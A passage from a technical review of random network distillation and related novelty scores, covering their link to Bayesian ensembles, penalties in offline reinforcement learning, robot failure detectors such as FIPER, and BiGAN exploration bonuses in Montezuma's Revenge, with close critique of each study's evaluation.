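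Adding the error of one output to an estimate of the posterior mean also gives a sample from the posterior, and K outputs give up to K independent samples. The estimate of the mean has to come from a separate network trained on the actual labels. The modified target is based on a similar construction that He and colleagues used in 2020 to make ensembles Bayesian.

Even an exact posterior would not flag the distant point in the linear example. With (1, 0) as the training input, the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 at (1, 1) and 10,000 − 10,000 = 0 at (100, 0). The zero correctly measures uncertainty, since anyone who knows that a function is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and knows its value at (1, 0), can work out its value at (100, 0). It fails as a measure of novelty because a Bayesian score measures how uncertain a function's value is under the prior's assumptions, and that uncertainty can be low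 even when the input is very unusual.

### A check with ten training points

Zanger and colleagues tested their results on small two-layer networks, using 10 training points and 5,000 test points drawn from a three-dimensional normal distribution. They compared an ensemble of 512 models, trained on a simple made-up function, to a single RND network with 512 outputs, and then repeated the comparison with the Bayesian versions of both.

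As the layers became wider, the average squared difference between the ensemble's variance and the RND error fell sharply. The two also became more closely correlated across test points and more similar in size. The trend was already present at widths people use in practice. Some disagreement would remain even at infinite width, because each method estimates the variance from only about 512 random draws. By the chi-squared formula, two such estimates typically differ by about 9%.

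The experiment supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about detection. The test points came from the same source as the training points, so they were not unseen inputs in the usual sense, and the researchers did not measure how well either score would separate test points from training points. Three-dimensional points are also much simpler than images.

The proofs apply only to networks that do not learn features, which is their main limitation. In an infinitely wide network, the hidden layers keep essentially the random features they started with, and training only changes how the network combines them. Networks of ordinary size change their features to suit the data, which is a large part of why they work well. Zanger and colleagues say it is still an open question how far the equivalence holds for these networks.

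Feature learning could make RND's scores differ from an ensemble's variance, because RND does not use labels. The variance of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks does not depend on the labels either, so RND can match such an ensemble trained on any task with the same inputs. In networks of finite width, the learned features depend on the task. An ensemble trained to tell cats from trucks may disagree about different inputs than one trained to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones. RND would give the same scores in both cases, so it could not match both ensembles.

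The proofs rely on several other assumptions that rarely hold in practice. The target, the predictor and the ensemble members must all have the same architecture. Training must use all the data at every step, with infinitely small steps, and continue until it converges. The training set must stay fixed, whereas an exploring agent keeps adding new experiences to it.

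## Logged data and robots: random-network error as an alarm

Random network distillation (RND) began as a reward for exploring, but the same score can also steer an agent trained on logged data away from actions that don't appear in that data, or warn that a robot is about to fail.

### Actions missing from the log

In medicine or driving, letting an agent learn by trial and error may be too dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains it on a fixed log of situations (states), actions and rewards. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and prefers actions with high estimates. Its estimates for actions absent from the log are guesses, and choosing the highest one favours guesses that are too high. An offline agent can't try the action to correct its estimate, so the error remains. It also spreads, because the estimate for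 each state builds on the estimates for the next.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting a novelty score b instead of adding it. Subtracting it from the logged rewards would do almost nothing, since logged actions have scores near zero. They subtract it from the value of the action the agent would take next, so Q(s, a) trains towards

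r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Here r is the logged reward, s′ the next state, a′ the agent's own choice there, and γ a discount slightly below 1.

They compared two versions of b on a log from Walker2d, a simulated walking robot in the D4RL benchmark. One was random-network error, computed on the state and action joined into a single list. The other was the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder that encodes the state and action into 12 numbers, then reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. To create unseen inputs, they kept each logged state and replaced its action with a random one, an action from elsewhere in the log, or a noisy copy of the original.

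The autoencoder mostly gave replaced actions higher scores than logged ones, and more noise raised the scores further. RND scored the two nearly the same. Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded that RND was not discriminative enough and suggested that it might suit images and discrete choices better. A Walker2d action has only six numbers and the autoencoder's code has twelve, so a narrow code doesn't explain the autoencoder's success. The KL penalty and the noise in the code presumably kept it from copying every action.

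With the autoencoder's penalty, their agent averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion logs and 42.6 on 12 logs of a simulated hand, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert. CQL, the strongest earlier method on both sets, averaged 52.3 and 40.3. They report that RND performed poorly as a penalty but give no scores for it.

### A predictor too small for its target

*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Walker2d comparison and got a very different result. RND separated logged from altered actions about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 networks.

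They searched the earlier team's code for the cause and found one difference, a predictor with two fewer layers than the target. Such a predictor may be unable to match the target even on logged actions, which would make the error high everywhere. This is the model misspecification that Burda and colleagues described. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the 2021 paper doesn't list its RND settings.

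Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the target network sometimes matched the target on unseen actions too, which keeps the error low on inputs it should flag. They therefore gave the two networks similar sizes. Critics of RND had worried about a predictor that imitates the target perfectly, and this is a mild case of that problem in practice.

### A penalty the agent can follow downhill

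Although RND separated the actions well, the agent learned badly and scored below CQL. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks unseen inputs above seen ones. A training penalty must also slope down towards the logged actions from wherever the agent starts, because the agent changes its action in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the penalty.

To isolate the problem, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates, so the agent was trained almost entirely to lower the penalty and should have learned to copy the logged actions. When the target network received state and action as one list, the penalty for the agent's actions stayed far above the penalty for logged actions, and the agent could even drift away from the logged actions. Of the target network designs they tried in this test, only feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) worked.

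In a FiLM target, the main network receives only the action and turns it into hidden values h. A separate layer turns the state into two lists of numbers, g(s) and c(s), and the network replaces h with

g(s) × h + c(s)

multiplying and adding entry by entry. The state can therefore change how strongly the action affects each hidden value, and in which direction.

If a hidden unit in an ordinary target network computes 2a + s from an action a and a state s, raising a by 1 adds 2 whether s is 1 or −1. A FiLM unit computes g(s)h + c(s). With h = 2a, g(s) = s and c(s) = 0, it gives 2a when s is 1 and −2a when s is −1, so the effect of the action reverses. A network that receives the action and state as one joined list can produce such effects only indirectly, through its later layers.

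A small example with four states and two-number actions showed the difference in slope. The logged actions for each state filled a different corner of a square. With FiLM, the penalty sloped smoothly towards the correct corner from everywhere, while with the joined list it sloped that way only from nearby and was noisy elsewhere. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in larger problems, but have not shown it.

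The predictor's design mattered as well. With a FiLM target, they compared four predictors on six logs. The best, which multiplied state and action values together in its first layer, averaged 99.9. FiLM averaged 95.0, a joined list 89.6 and a simpler form of multiplication, called gating, 67.3. They used the best one in the full tests:

| Method | Ensemble | Locomotion (18 logs) | Maze navigation (6 logs) |
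|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | None | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| RND with FiLM | None | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| EDAC | Up to 50 networks | 85.2 | – |
| RORL | Up to 20 networks | 85.7 (15 logs) | 65.2 |
| MSG | Yes | – | 83.6 |

The locomotion average for RORL leaves out three logs that were fairly easy for the other methods. On the 15 logs with results for both RORL and RND, RND averages 82.3, so RORL's lead is 3.4 points rather than 0.5. RND's main advantage is speed. A million training steps took about 20 minutes, compared with seven hours for an ensemble of 500.

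The scores are optimistic for a user who has only a log. Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each log, and the best locomotion weights ranged from 0.1 to 25. Finding a weight that gave satisfactory results required running at least five trained agents in the simulator, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

The two papers don't show whether RND or the autoencoder is the better penalty, because neither trained the same agent with a working version of each. On the 12 kinds of locomotion log that both papers used, the autoencoder agent averaged 2 points below CQL and the RND agent about 14 above it. But the learning algorithms and tuning differed, and CQL's average was 52.3 in one paper and 61.6 in the other, probably because the logs came from different releases. Researchers also still disagree about how well RND distinguishes unseen inputs from familiar ones.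 Yang and colleagues, who tested their version with several random targets on D4RL in 2024, still consider this a weakness of the original method.

### An unfamiliar scene is not a failed task

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Many policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and randomly sample a short sequence of future movements, called a chunk. Policies fail in too many ways for researchers to collect examples of every failure in advance, so researchers train novelty scores on successful runs and use them as alarms.

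But an unfamiliar observation and a failure can each occur without the other. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and the robot still succeeded in 58% of 50 runs. In a simulated task with no such changes, another policy sometimes let a square nut slip from the gripper or left it tilted on its peg.

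The test runs in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) show how much this limits a pure novelty detector. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushes blocks into boxes of matching colours. It failed in 11% of 100 ordinary runs and 43% of 300 runs with altered blocks and boxes. A detector that perfectly identified the altered runs would catch 92% of the failures but also flag 66% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.59 and 0.56 for the other two simulated tasks.

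Xu and colleagues had this difficulty on real robots. When they set thresholds using successful runs in the ordinary setting, most scores performed worse in altered settings, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Calibrating on successes from the altered setting helped, but a user would have to collect such runs for every new environment. They also note that many flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. In simulation, where the camera moved up 10 centimetres during the run, thresholds from the ordinary setting still worked well.

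### Random-network error against density

The same study compared nine scores, none based on an autoencoder. RND received recent observations and the planned movements. The score closest to it in performance, logpZO, uses a normalizing flow, which learns to turn familiar observations into standard random noise. An observation that becomes an unusually large noise vector counts as unfamiliar.

RND was consistently good but seldom the best. Across eight simulated settings and two accuracy measures, it was among the top three scores in 10 of 16 comparisons and logpZO in 11, but RND came first in only two and logpZO in nine or ten (the paper gives both counts). On real robots, RND was in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons and never first, while logpZO was in the top three in 9 and first in seven. RND also tended to give later warnings in simulation, although on average still before a successful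 run would have ended. Xu and colleagues invented logpZO, so they may have tuned it better than the other scores.

### Two signals instead of one

Römer and colleagues combine RND with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about what to do next. Their detector, FIPER, sounds an alarm only when both scores are high.

Its RND networks take their input from the policy's encoder, which compresses camera observations into between 64 and 512 numbers. Both the target and the predictor use this encoder with its weights frozen. The target adds four layers and the predictor adds six. An encoder trained with the policy should discard visual details that don't affect the robot's movements, and RND can then learn from as few as ten runs. The researchers report that RND on raw images did significantly worse, but they give no figures. However, RND can't detect anything the encoder has discarded, even if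 it matters to the task.

The second score, action-chunk entropy, comes from sampling many chunks for the same observation. For each future step, the program divides space into small cells and computes

−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of samples that put the gripper in a given cell. It then adds up the results over the steps in the chunk.

Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because a task can have several good solutions. Suppose the policy has two clear plans for passing an obstacle, with half the samples going left and half going right, in two cells 20 centimetres apart. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the policy has no clear plan and the samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring one-centimetre cells, the standard deviation falls to about 2.3 centimetres while the entropy rises to 3 bits.

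Another action-based score, STAC, measures how much successive plans disagree. It is part of Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). That thesis treats erratic behaviour as only one kind of failure, because a policy that keeps repeating the same movement can leave the robot stalled or drifting.

FIPER adds up each of its scores over a sliding window of recent steps, so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

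### Thresholds from successful runs

FIPER sets its thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. One option is conformal prediction, which takes the highest score from each successful run and sorts these maxima. For a false-alarm rate of at most 10% with 50 runs, the threshold is the 46th lowest maximum. A new successful run from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding this threshold at any point.

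With ten calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is about 9%, or 1 in 11, even with the threshold set at the highest maximum error. Römer and colleagues average their results over ten target rates from 10% down to 1%, but for the real tasks the guarantee is possible only at 10%. The guarantee also requires separate runs for training RND and for calibration, and they used the same runs for both. RND's error is probably lower on runs it trained on, which would make the thresholds too low. The guarantee also doesn't cover altered settings.

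FIPER's main results use a different threshold, set separately for each time step, which has no such guarantee and gives many more chances for a false alarm. If each run had ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of successful runs would trigger at least one. In the tests, this threshold flagged 35% of successful runs and caught about 91% of failures. The two conformal thresholds flagged only 13% and 16% of successful runs, but they caught fewer failures, 59% and 72%, and warned later.

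### Accuracy and warning time

The three simulated tasks were sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object into place, with 300 to 800 test runs each. On real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table, with 20 test runs each. The rivals included logpZO, STAC, RND applied to the planned movements, and a clustering method that measures an observation's distance from typical ones. These are averages over the five tasks, with warning time as a share of the longest allowed run:

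| Detector | Failures caught | Successes passed | Balanced accuracy | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| RND on movements | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| RND on embeddings | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (both) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

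RND on embeddings warned early but flagged more than half of the successful runs. Entropy alone accounted for most of FIPER's accuracy, and adding RND mainly reduced false alarms. If either signal alone could trigger the alarm, FIPER would catch every failure at the same kind of threshold but also flag 95% of successful runs.

FIPER leads on average, but on each simulated task the best rival matched or slightly beat its balanced accuracy. Its largest lead, 0.85 against 0.67, was on the pretzel task, which had only 20 test runs. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on the test runs.

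### A clock that matches the detector

Römer and colleagues noticed that adding up scores from the start of a run identifies failures largely because failed runs last longer. Most failed runs continue to the time limit, while successful runs usually stop at success. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how far run length alone could explain FIPER's results. They reran FIPER's code but replaced the scores with a clock that counts steps and receives no data from the robot. They calibrated the clock on successful runs, in the same way as the scores.

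The table also includes time-weighted accuracy, which Römer and colleagues introduced to reward early warnings. It works like balanced accuracy, but a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm comes.

| Task | FIPER, balanced | Clock, balanced | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
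| T-shape | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. Its time-weighted accuracy was never significantly higher than FIPER's and was clearly lower on stacking and the pretzel task, so FIPER's early warnings on those two tasks can't come from elapsed time alone. But a detector that never sounds an alarm, or always sounds one at the first step, has a time-weighted accuracy of 0.5, and FIPER was only slightly above that on sorting and the T-shape. When Li and colleagues chose FIPER's settings on one half of the test runs and scored it on the other, its time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on the pretzel task.

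They confirmed the effect of run length in 816 new simulated runs of another robot policy. Stopping each run at success, rather than after a fixed time, raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

A fairer test compares only runs still in progress at the same moment, where elapsed time alone can't score above 0.5. A quarter of the way through the longest run, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking. RND on embeddings, without the entropy score, did at least as well, at 0.575 and 0.650. On the T-shape task, FIPER was no better than chance at a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

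## Three scores compared on two rooms of a video game

*Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, March 2025) is one of the few papers to compare a BiGAN score, an autoencoder's reconstruction error and random-network prediction error on the same images. It uses a BiGAN to reward a learning agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The images were frames from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level. The game is a standard test of exploration because its rewards are so far apart.

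The BiGAN score outperformed random-network prediction error (RND), a variational autoencoder and each of its own two terms used alone. But the comparison covered only two rooms and used KL divergence, which can rank detectors differently from AUROC.

### Why add the two terms

An exploring agent almost never receives exactly the same frame twice, so a useful novelty score has to be low for frames that resemble earlier ones and high only for frames from somewhere new.

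Adventurer uses the weighted sum from the first BiGAN detector, with a weight of 0.9 on the pixel term (L_G) and 0.1 on feature matching (L_D). According to Liu and Liu, L_G is clearly higher for a new room, but it is also rather high for new frames from a familiar room, because the model doesn't reconstruct them well. L_D stays low for these frames because their features match those of visited frames, but it is only slightly higher for a new room. They argue that the sum keeps the strength of each term.

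A weighted sum of two flawed scores can beat both if their random variations partly cancel. Suppose that unseen frames are 3 standard deviations above seen ones on each score, and that the two scores have equal spread and vary independently. Their sum has twice the gap but only √2 times the spread, so it puts unseen frames 4.2 standard deviations above seen ones. If the scores rise and fall together, the gap stays at 3 standard deviations. L_G and L_D compare the same frame with the same copy, so they are probably far from independent.

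### Aeroplanes and a second class

Liu and Liu first adapted the digit test that Burda and colleagues had used for RND. They trained the BiGAN on all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of class 0 (aeroplanes) plus 0 to 5,000 images of a second class, then averaged its score over the test images of the second class. The average fell as they added more images of the second class to the training set.

In this version, the training set grows from 5,000 images to 10,000, so some of the fall in the score could come from having more data of any kind. The original avoided this problem by keeping the training set the same size. One could control for this by adding 5,000 images of a third class instead and checking whether the score for the second class also falls.

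The test also covers only the BiGAN score, so it can't show whether RND or an autoencoder would have done better. Like the digit test, it reports only averages.

### Two rooms, each split in half

For the main comparison, Liu and Liu sampled frames at random from two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and split each room's frames into two parts, D1a and D1b for the first room and D2a and D2b for the second. D1a and D2a had equal numbers of frames.

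In the first setting, each detector trained on D1a alone. D1b then represents familiar situations, and D2b represents unfamiliar ones. The measure was

KL(D1b ‖ D1a) − KL(D2b ‖ D1a)

where KL(P ‖ Q) is the KL divergence between the scores of the frames in P and the scores of the frames in Q. Lower is better. Held-out frames from the first room should have scores like those of the training frames, which makes the first term small, and frames from the new room should have different scores, which makes the second term large.

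In the second setting, each detector trained on D1a and D2a together, so both rooms were familiar. The measure was

KL(D1b ‖ D1a) + KL(D2b ‖ D2a)

and lower is again better.

The combined BiGAN score did best in the first setting, with RND second. The variational autoencoder separated the new room from the training frames, but it also had the largest difference between training frames and held-out frames from the same room. L_G had the same fault to a lesser degree. L_D scored training and held-out frames similarly, but its scores for the new room were not much different.

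In the second setting, the combined score again came first. L_D was close behind, followed by RND and L_G, and the variational autoencoder came last.

These results fit the argument for adding the two terms, but Liu and Liu chose the weight of 0.9 from four candidates by minimising the same KL measures they reported. L_G and L_D alone are the same score with weights of 1 and 0, so the test compares the best of four mixtures with the two extremes, which favours the mixture. This advantage may be small, because Zenati and colleagues had already used 0.9, but measuring how much of the lead would remain requires a new pair of rooms.

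### What KL divergence rewards

KL divergence measures how different two sets of scores are, while a detector needs one set to be higher than the other. For two bell curves with the same spread, KL is half the square of the distance between their means, in standard deviations. The table compares it with AUROC for some invented detectors:

| Scores of unseen frames, compared with seen frames | KL | AUROC |
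|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations higher | 4.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 standard deviations lower | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 6 standard deviations higher | 18 | almost 1 |
| Same mean, five times the spread | 10.4 | 0.50 |

KL does not depend on whether unseen frames score higher or lower than seen ones. Reversing the sign of every score leaves KL unchanged but turns a good detector into one that ranks almost every pair backwards. A difference in spread also raises KL. The detector with the wider spread has more than twice the KL of the one with an AUROC of 0.98, but ranks unseen frames no better than guessing.

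KL also has no upper limit. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 standard deviations quadruples it, while AUROC can rise by only 0.02. If the new room's frames all score higher than any training frame, the exact KL between the two samples is infinite, so any finite figure depends on how the experimenter groups or smooths the scores.

Liu and Liu's plots show that, under all five scores, most frames from the first room scored lower than frames from the new room. Each score therefore correctly ranked most pairs made up of one frame from each room. KL may have given different ratings to detectors that AUROC would have rated about equally.

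The subtraction in the first setting adds a further difficulty, because neither of its terms compares the new room with held-out frames from the familiar one. Two more invented detectors show the effect:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out frames, above training frames | 0 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
| New room, above training frames | 3 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations |
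| Measure in the first setting (lower is better) | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| AUROC, new room against held-out frames | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two detectors separate the new room from held-out frames equally well, but the measure rates B much higher. B also gives high scores to unfamiliar frames from a familiar room, which is the fault Liu and Liu wanted to avoid.

In the second setting, a detector that gave every frame a random score would get a perfect result, because training and held-out frames would have the same distribution of scores and both KL terms would be zero. This may partly explain why L_D did so well there, since it had hardly distinguished between the two rooms in the first setting. The formula also compares each room only with itself, so a detector could get a perfect result even if it scored every frame of the second room higher than any frame of the first. With a single threshold, one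 familiar room would then count as more novel than the other.

An AUROC for D2b against D1b would have avoided most of these difficulties. A false-alarm rate on D1b would have measured how often each score wrongly flags new frames from a familiar room.

### How different are two rooms?

Two rooms of one game are a very small sample, and they are also easy to tell apart. Kamar, Üre and Ünal (2022) found why when they built a similar bonus in *GAN-based Intrinsic Exploration For Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a GAN on the frames an agent had visited, then an encoder for the GAN, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the reconstruction error. In Montezuma's Revenge, the background stays still until the character leaves the room, so the error was small even in a part of the room the agent had never reached, and much larger when the agent entered a new room.

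If the character covers 1% of the screen, moving it changes at most about 2% of the pixels, whereas a new room can change most of the layout. A frame's distance from the average training frame, which takes no neural network to compute, might be enough to separate the two rooms. The comparison includes no baseline this simple, so it is hard to tell how much of each detector's success comes from the rooms being easy to tell apart.

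The held-out frames are probably an easy test too. Successive frames of a video game are nearly identical, so a random split likely leaves many frames in D1b with a close match in D1a. The experiment then covers near-copies and completely different backgrounds, but nothing in between, such as a familiar room after the player has taken the key. It therefore can't show whether a BiGAN would detect the small changes that RND mostly missed in work by Pecháč and colleagues.

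Kamar and colleagues also found that the contrast between rooms can interfere with exploration. They standardised each bonus by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, which amplified small differences within a room. Suppose the error is 0.010 in a familiar part of the room and 0.012 in a new part, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The two bonuses then differ by 2. If large errors from new rooms raise the standard deviation to 0.02, the bonuses differ by only 0.1, and the agent has little incentive to finish exploring the old room.

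### From novelty score to reward

To use a novelty score for exploration, a program adds it to the game's own reward:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a persistent bonus changes the task and may lead the trained agent away from the best strategy. Liu and Liu retrain the BiGAN on newly visited frames after each round of play, so the bonus fades for familiar places. They judge the agent only by the game's own rewards.

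Adventurer works with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Liu and Liu separately estimate how good each action was for the game reward and for the bonus, then add the two estimates with the weight β.

Because the novelty bonus fades as the agent gets to know the area around its starting point, nothing there leads it back to the edge of the unexplored region. If the simulator can restore a saved state, Adventurer keeps a memory of the states with the highest novelty scores and starts new games from them. This almost doubled performance. Liu and Liu ran every method with and without such restarts, so the comparison with other methods does not depend on the restarts.

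They ran each experiment six times with different random seeds. The rivals were PPO without a bonus, RND, a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error, and GAEX, a bonus based on a discriminator. The results against RND were as follows:

| Task | Adventurer compared with RND |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | More than 20% higher |
| Gravitar (an Atari game with rare rewards) | More than 20% higher |
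| Solaris (an Atari game with long-delayed rewards) | About equal |
| FetchPickAndPlace (a simulated robot arm) | About equal |
| HandManipulateBlock (a simulated robot hand) | Better |

The bonuses clearly sped up the robot arm's learning. PPO alone needed about 400,000 training samples to succeed 40% of the time, whereas Adventurer and RND each needed about 100,000. In Solaris without restarts, no method did better than PPO alone.

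Liu and Liu suggest that random features may be too limited to represent varied situations, which would explain RND's lower scores. They attribute the variational autoencoder's erratic learning to large reconstruction errors on every frame. The BiGAN score came first and RND second in Montezuma's Revenge, as in the two-room test. But both tests used the same game, and the combined score's weight had been chosen on frames from it.

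Liu and Liu also note that training the BiGAN takes a fair amount of time and computation. RND trains only one network, so the BiGAN could score 20% higher than RND after the same number of frames but lower after the same amount of computation.

### GAEX, a bonus from the discriminator alone

GAEX has no encoder and makes no reconstruction. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary GAN on the states an agent had visited. They set the bonus for a state s to

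β(1 − D(s))²

where D(s) is the discriminator's estimate that s is a real, visited state. With β at 30, the value they used for their main results, a state rated 0.9 earns 0.3 and a state rated 0.1 earns 24.3.

If the generator is perfect, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every visited state, as with a BiGAN, so each of these states earns the same bonus of 7.5. The bonus then no longer favors rarely visited states over common ones, although receiving it at every step still rewards the agent for staying alive.

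Hong and colleagues therefore had to keep the generator from becoming too good. Updating the generator and discriminator equally often worked, but update ratios of 1:10 and 10:1 failed completely, even in their simplest environment. In the game Venture, the method worked only when they trained the GAN every 100 steps while training the agent every 4.

The generator was still essential. The simplest environment was a row of states with a small reward at the left end and a reward a thousand times larger at the right end. With rows of 200 or 1,000 states, GAEX reached the far end. An agent with a discriminator but no generator explored at most a quarter of the row, because without generated states the discriminator has no examples of unvisited states.

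For the Atari games, Hong and colleagues did not give the discriminator the full screen, but reduced four successive frames to 148 numbers: an 8 by 8 version of the first frame and 84 averages that track movement along the rows and columns. They write early in the paper that raw pixels can go straight into the network, but in an appendix they call this reduction necessary. GAEX's results on these games therefore come from a discriminator that used a hand-designed summary, which may leave out many of the details that distinguish one situation from another.

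Kamar and colleagues criticise GAEX because its two networks are hard to balance and because nothing guarantees how a discriminator will respond to a state unlike both the visited and the generated ones. A BiGAN's discriminator has no such theoretical guarantee either. Liu and Liu say that GAEX works much like L_D, and report that both give similar scores to visited, nearly visited and unvisited states. But GAEX uses the discriminator's final output, while L_D uses its internal features, and in ALAD those two kinds of score sometimes performed very differently. GAEX's weak results in the games are therefore poor evidence about feature matching.

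### One bonus, very different game scores

A game score measures detection only indirectly. The novelty score is scaled, weighted and fed to a learning algorithm before it affects the agent's behaviour, which then determines the frames the detector trains on next. Any of these stages can cause an agent with a worse detector to get a higher game score than one with a better detector, for example if the worse detector's bonus fades at a rate that suits the agent's learning better.

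Results for RND show how much the rest of the system matters. Burda and colleagues combined it with PPO and trained for 1.97 billion frames. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, a study first presented at a conference in 2020, tested several bonuses with one fixed agent for 200 million frames. Their agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the older deep Q-network. Without a bonus, it explored only by taking an occasional random action, a method called ε-greedy. These are the average scores:

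| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Rainbow alone | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |

In Venture, PPO scored nothing without RND and beat the average human score of 1,188 with it, but RND did not help Rainbow. In Gravitar, RND raised PPO's score by 14% and lowered Rainbow's by 38%. Judging RND as a novelty detector by these scores would lead to opposite conclusions depending on the learner.

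Adventurer's lead of more than 20% over RND in Gravitar also looks less impressive next to Rainbow, which improved by 60% when it had no bonus. A new bonus could beat RND in such a game just by distracting the agent less. That probably doesn't fully explain Adventurer's lead, because PPO without a bonus did worse in Gravitar.

Rainbow with RND had a higher average score than Rainbow alone on 25 of the 60 Atari games, a lower one on 34, and the same on one. Many of the differences are tiny, but in Chopper Command the score fell from 12,578 to 2,675 with RND. Taïga and colleagues found that good performance in Montezuma's Revenge went with worse performance across the other games. Choosing the settings on five other games did not change the overall results. They suggest that Rainbow may already get some of the benefit of a bonus by replaying rare, important experiences more often.

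Liu and Liu chose RND for comparison because, they say, it beats other pure novelty methods on most tasks. They cite this study and the original RND paper for that claim, but the study's conclusion is less favourable to RND. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored 5,199, and a much older bonus, which estimates how often the agent has visited similar frames, scored 5,028. On the other games with rare rewards, none of the bonuses gave a clear advantage over ε-greedy exploration.

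The study probably understates how well RND can perform with its original training method. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), explains that the experiments used only RND's bonus formula and left out other techniques from the original RND paper that were critical to its final performance. One of these was to keep counting bonuses after "game over", so that an agent is not deterred from trying a risky jump towards an unexplored room.

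Such techniques have large effects even when the novelty score stays the same. Burda and colleagues greatly improved their results in Montezuma's Revenge by raising the discount factor for game points from 0.99 to 0.999, which gives more weight to points far in the future. Their agent eventually averaged 7,570 points with 32 copies of the game running at once, and 10,070 with 1,024 copies and about ten times as many frames.

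The choice of learner can matter even more. Hong and colleagues list a score of 525 for RND in Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, while Taïga and colleagues got 5,189 with RND and Rainbow after the same number of frames. Hong and colleagues call GAEX's best result, 1,540 points in Venture, state of the art, but Rainbow later scored 1,592 without any bonus.

### Six runs of a game with rare rewards

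Points in Montezuma's Revenge come in large, infrequent amounts, so a few lucky events can change an average a lot. Kamar and colleagues' agent found that killing one enemy earned 3,000 points, then kept doing that instead of exploring further. Its average score settled at about 3,600. If one of six runs finds a 3,000-point reward and the others don't, the average rises by 500 points, which is 10% of a typical score of 5,000.

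Burda and colleagues averaged one set of results over five random seeds, then found a large discrepancy when they later ran ten seeds with the best setting. They think the likely cause is that a single early choice, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right door, can decide the outcome of a run, which produces many outliers. Changes to their code may also have contributed. Adventurer's lead in this game, with six seeds, is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

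Even a perfect ranking of familiar and unfamiliar frames would not by itself fix some failures of exploration. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to reach. Burda and colleagues found that their agent seldom did this, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for opening a door.

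A novelty score can also work as intended but lead to useless behaviour. After collecting all the rewards it could reliably get, the RND agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, which gained it nothing. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

### Later uses of these bonuses

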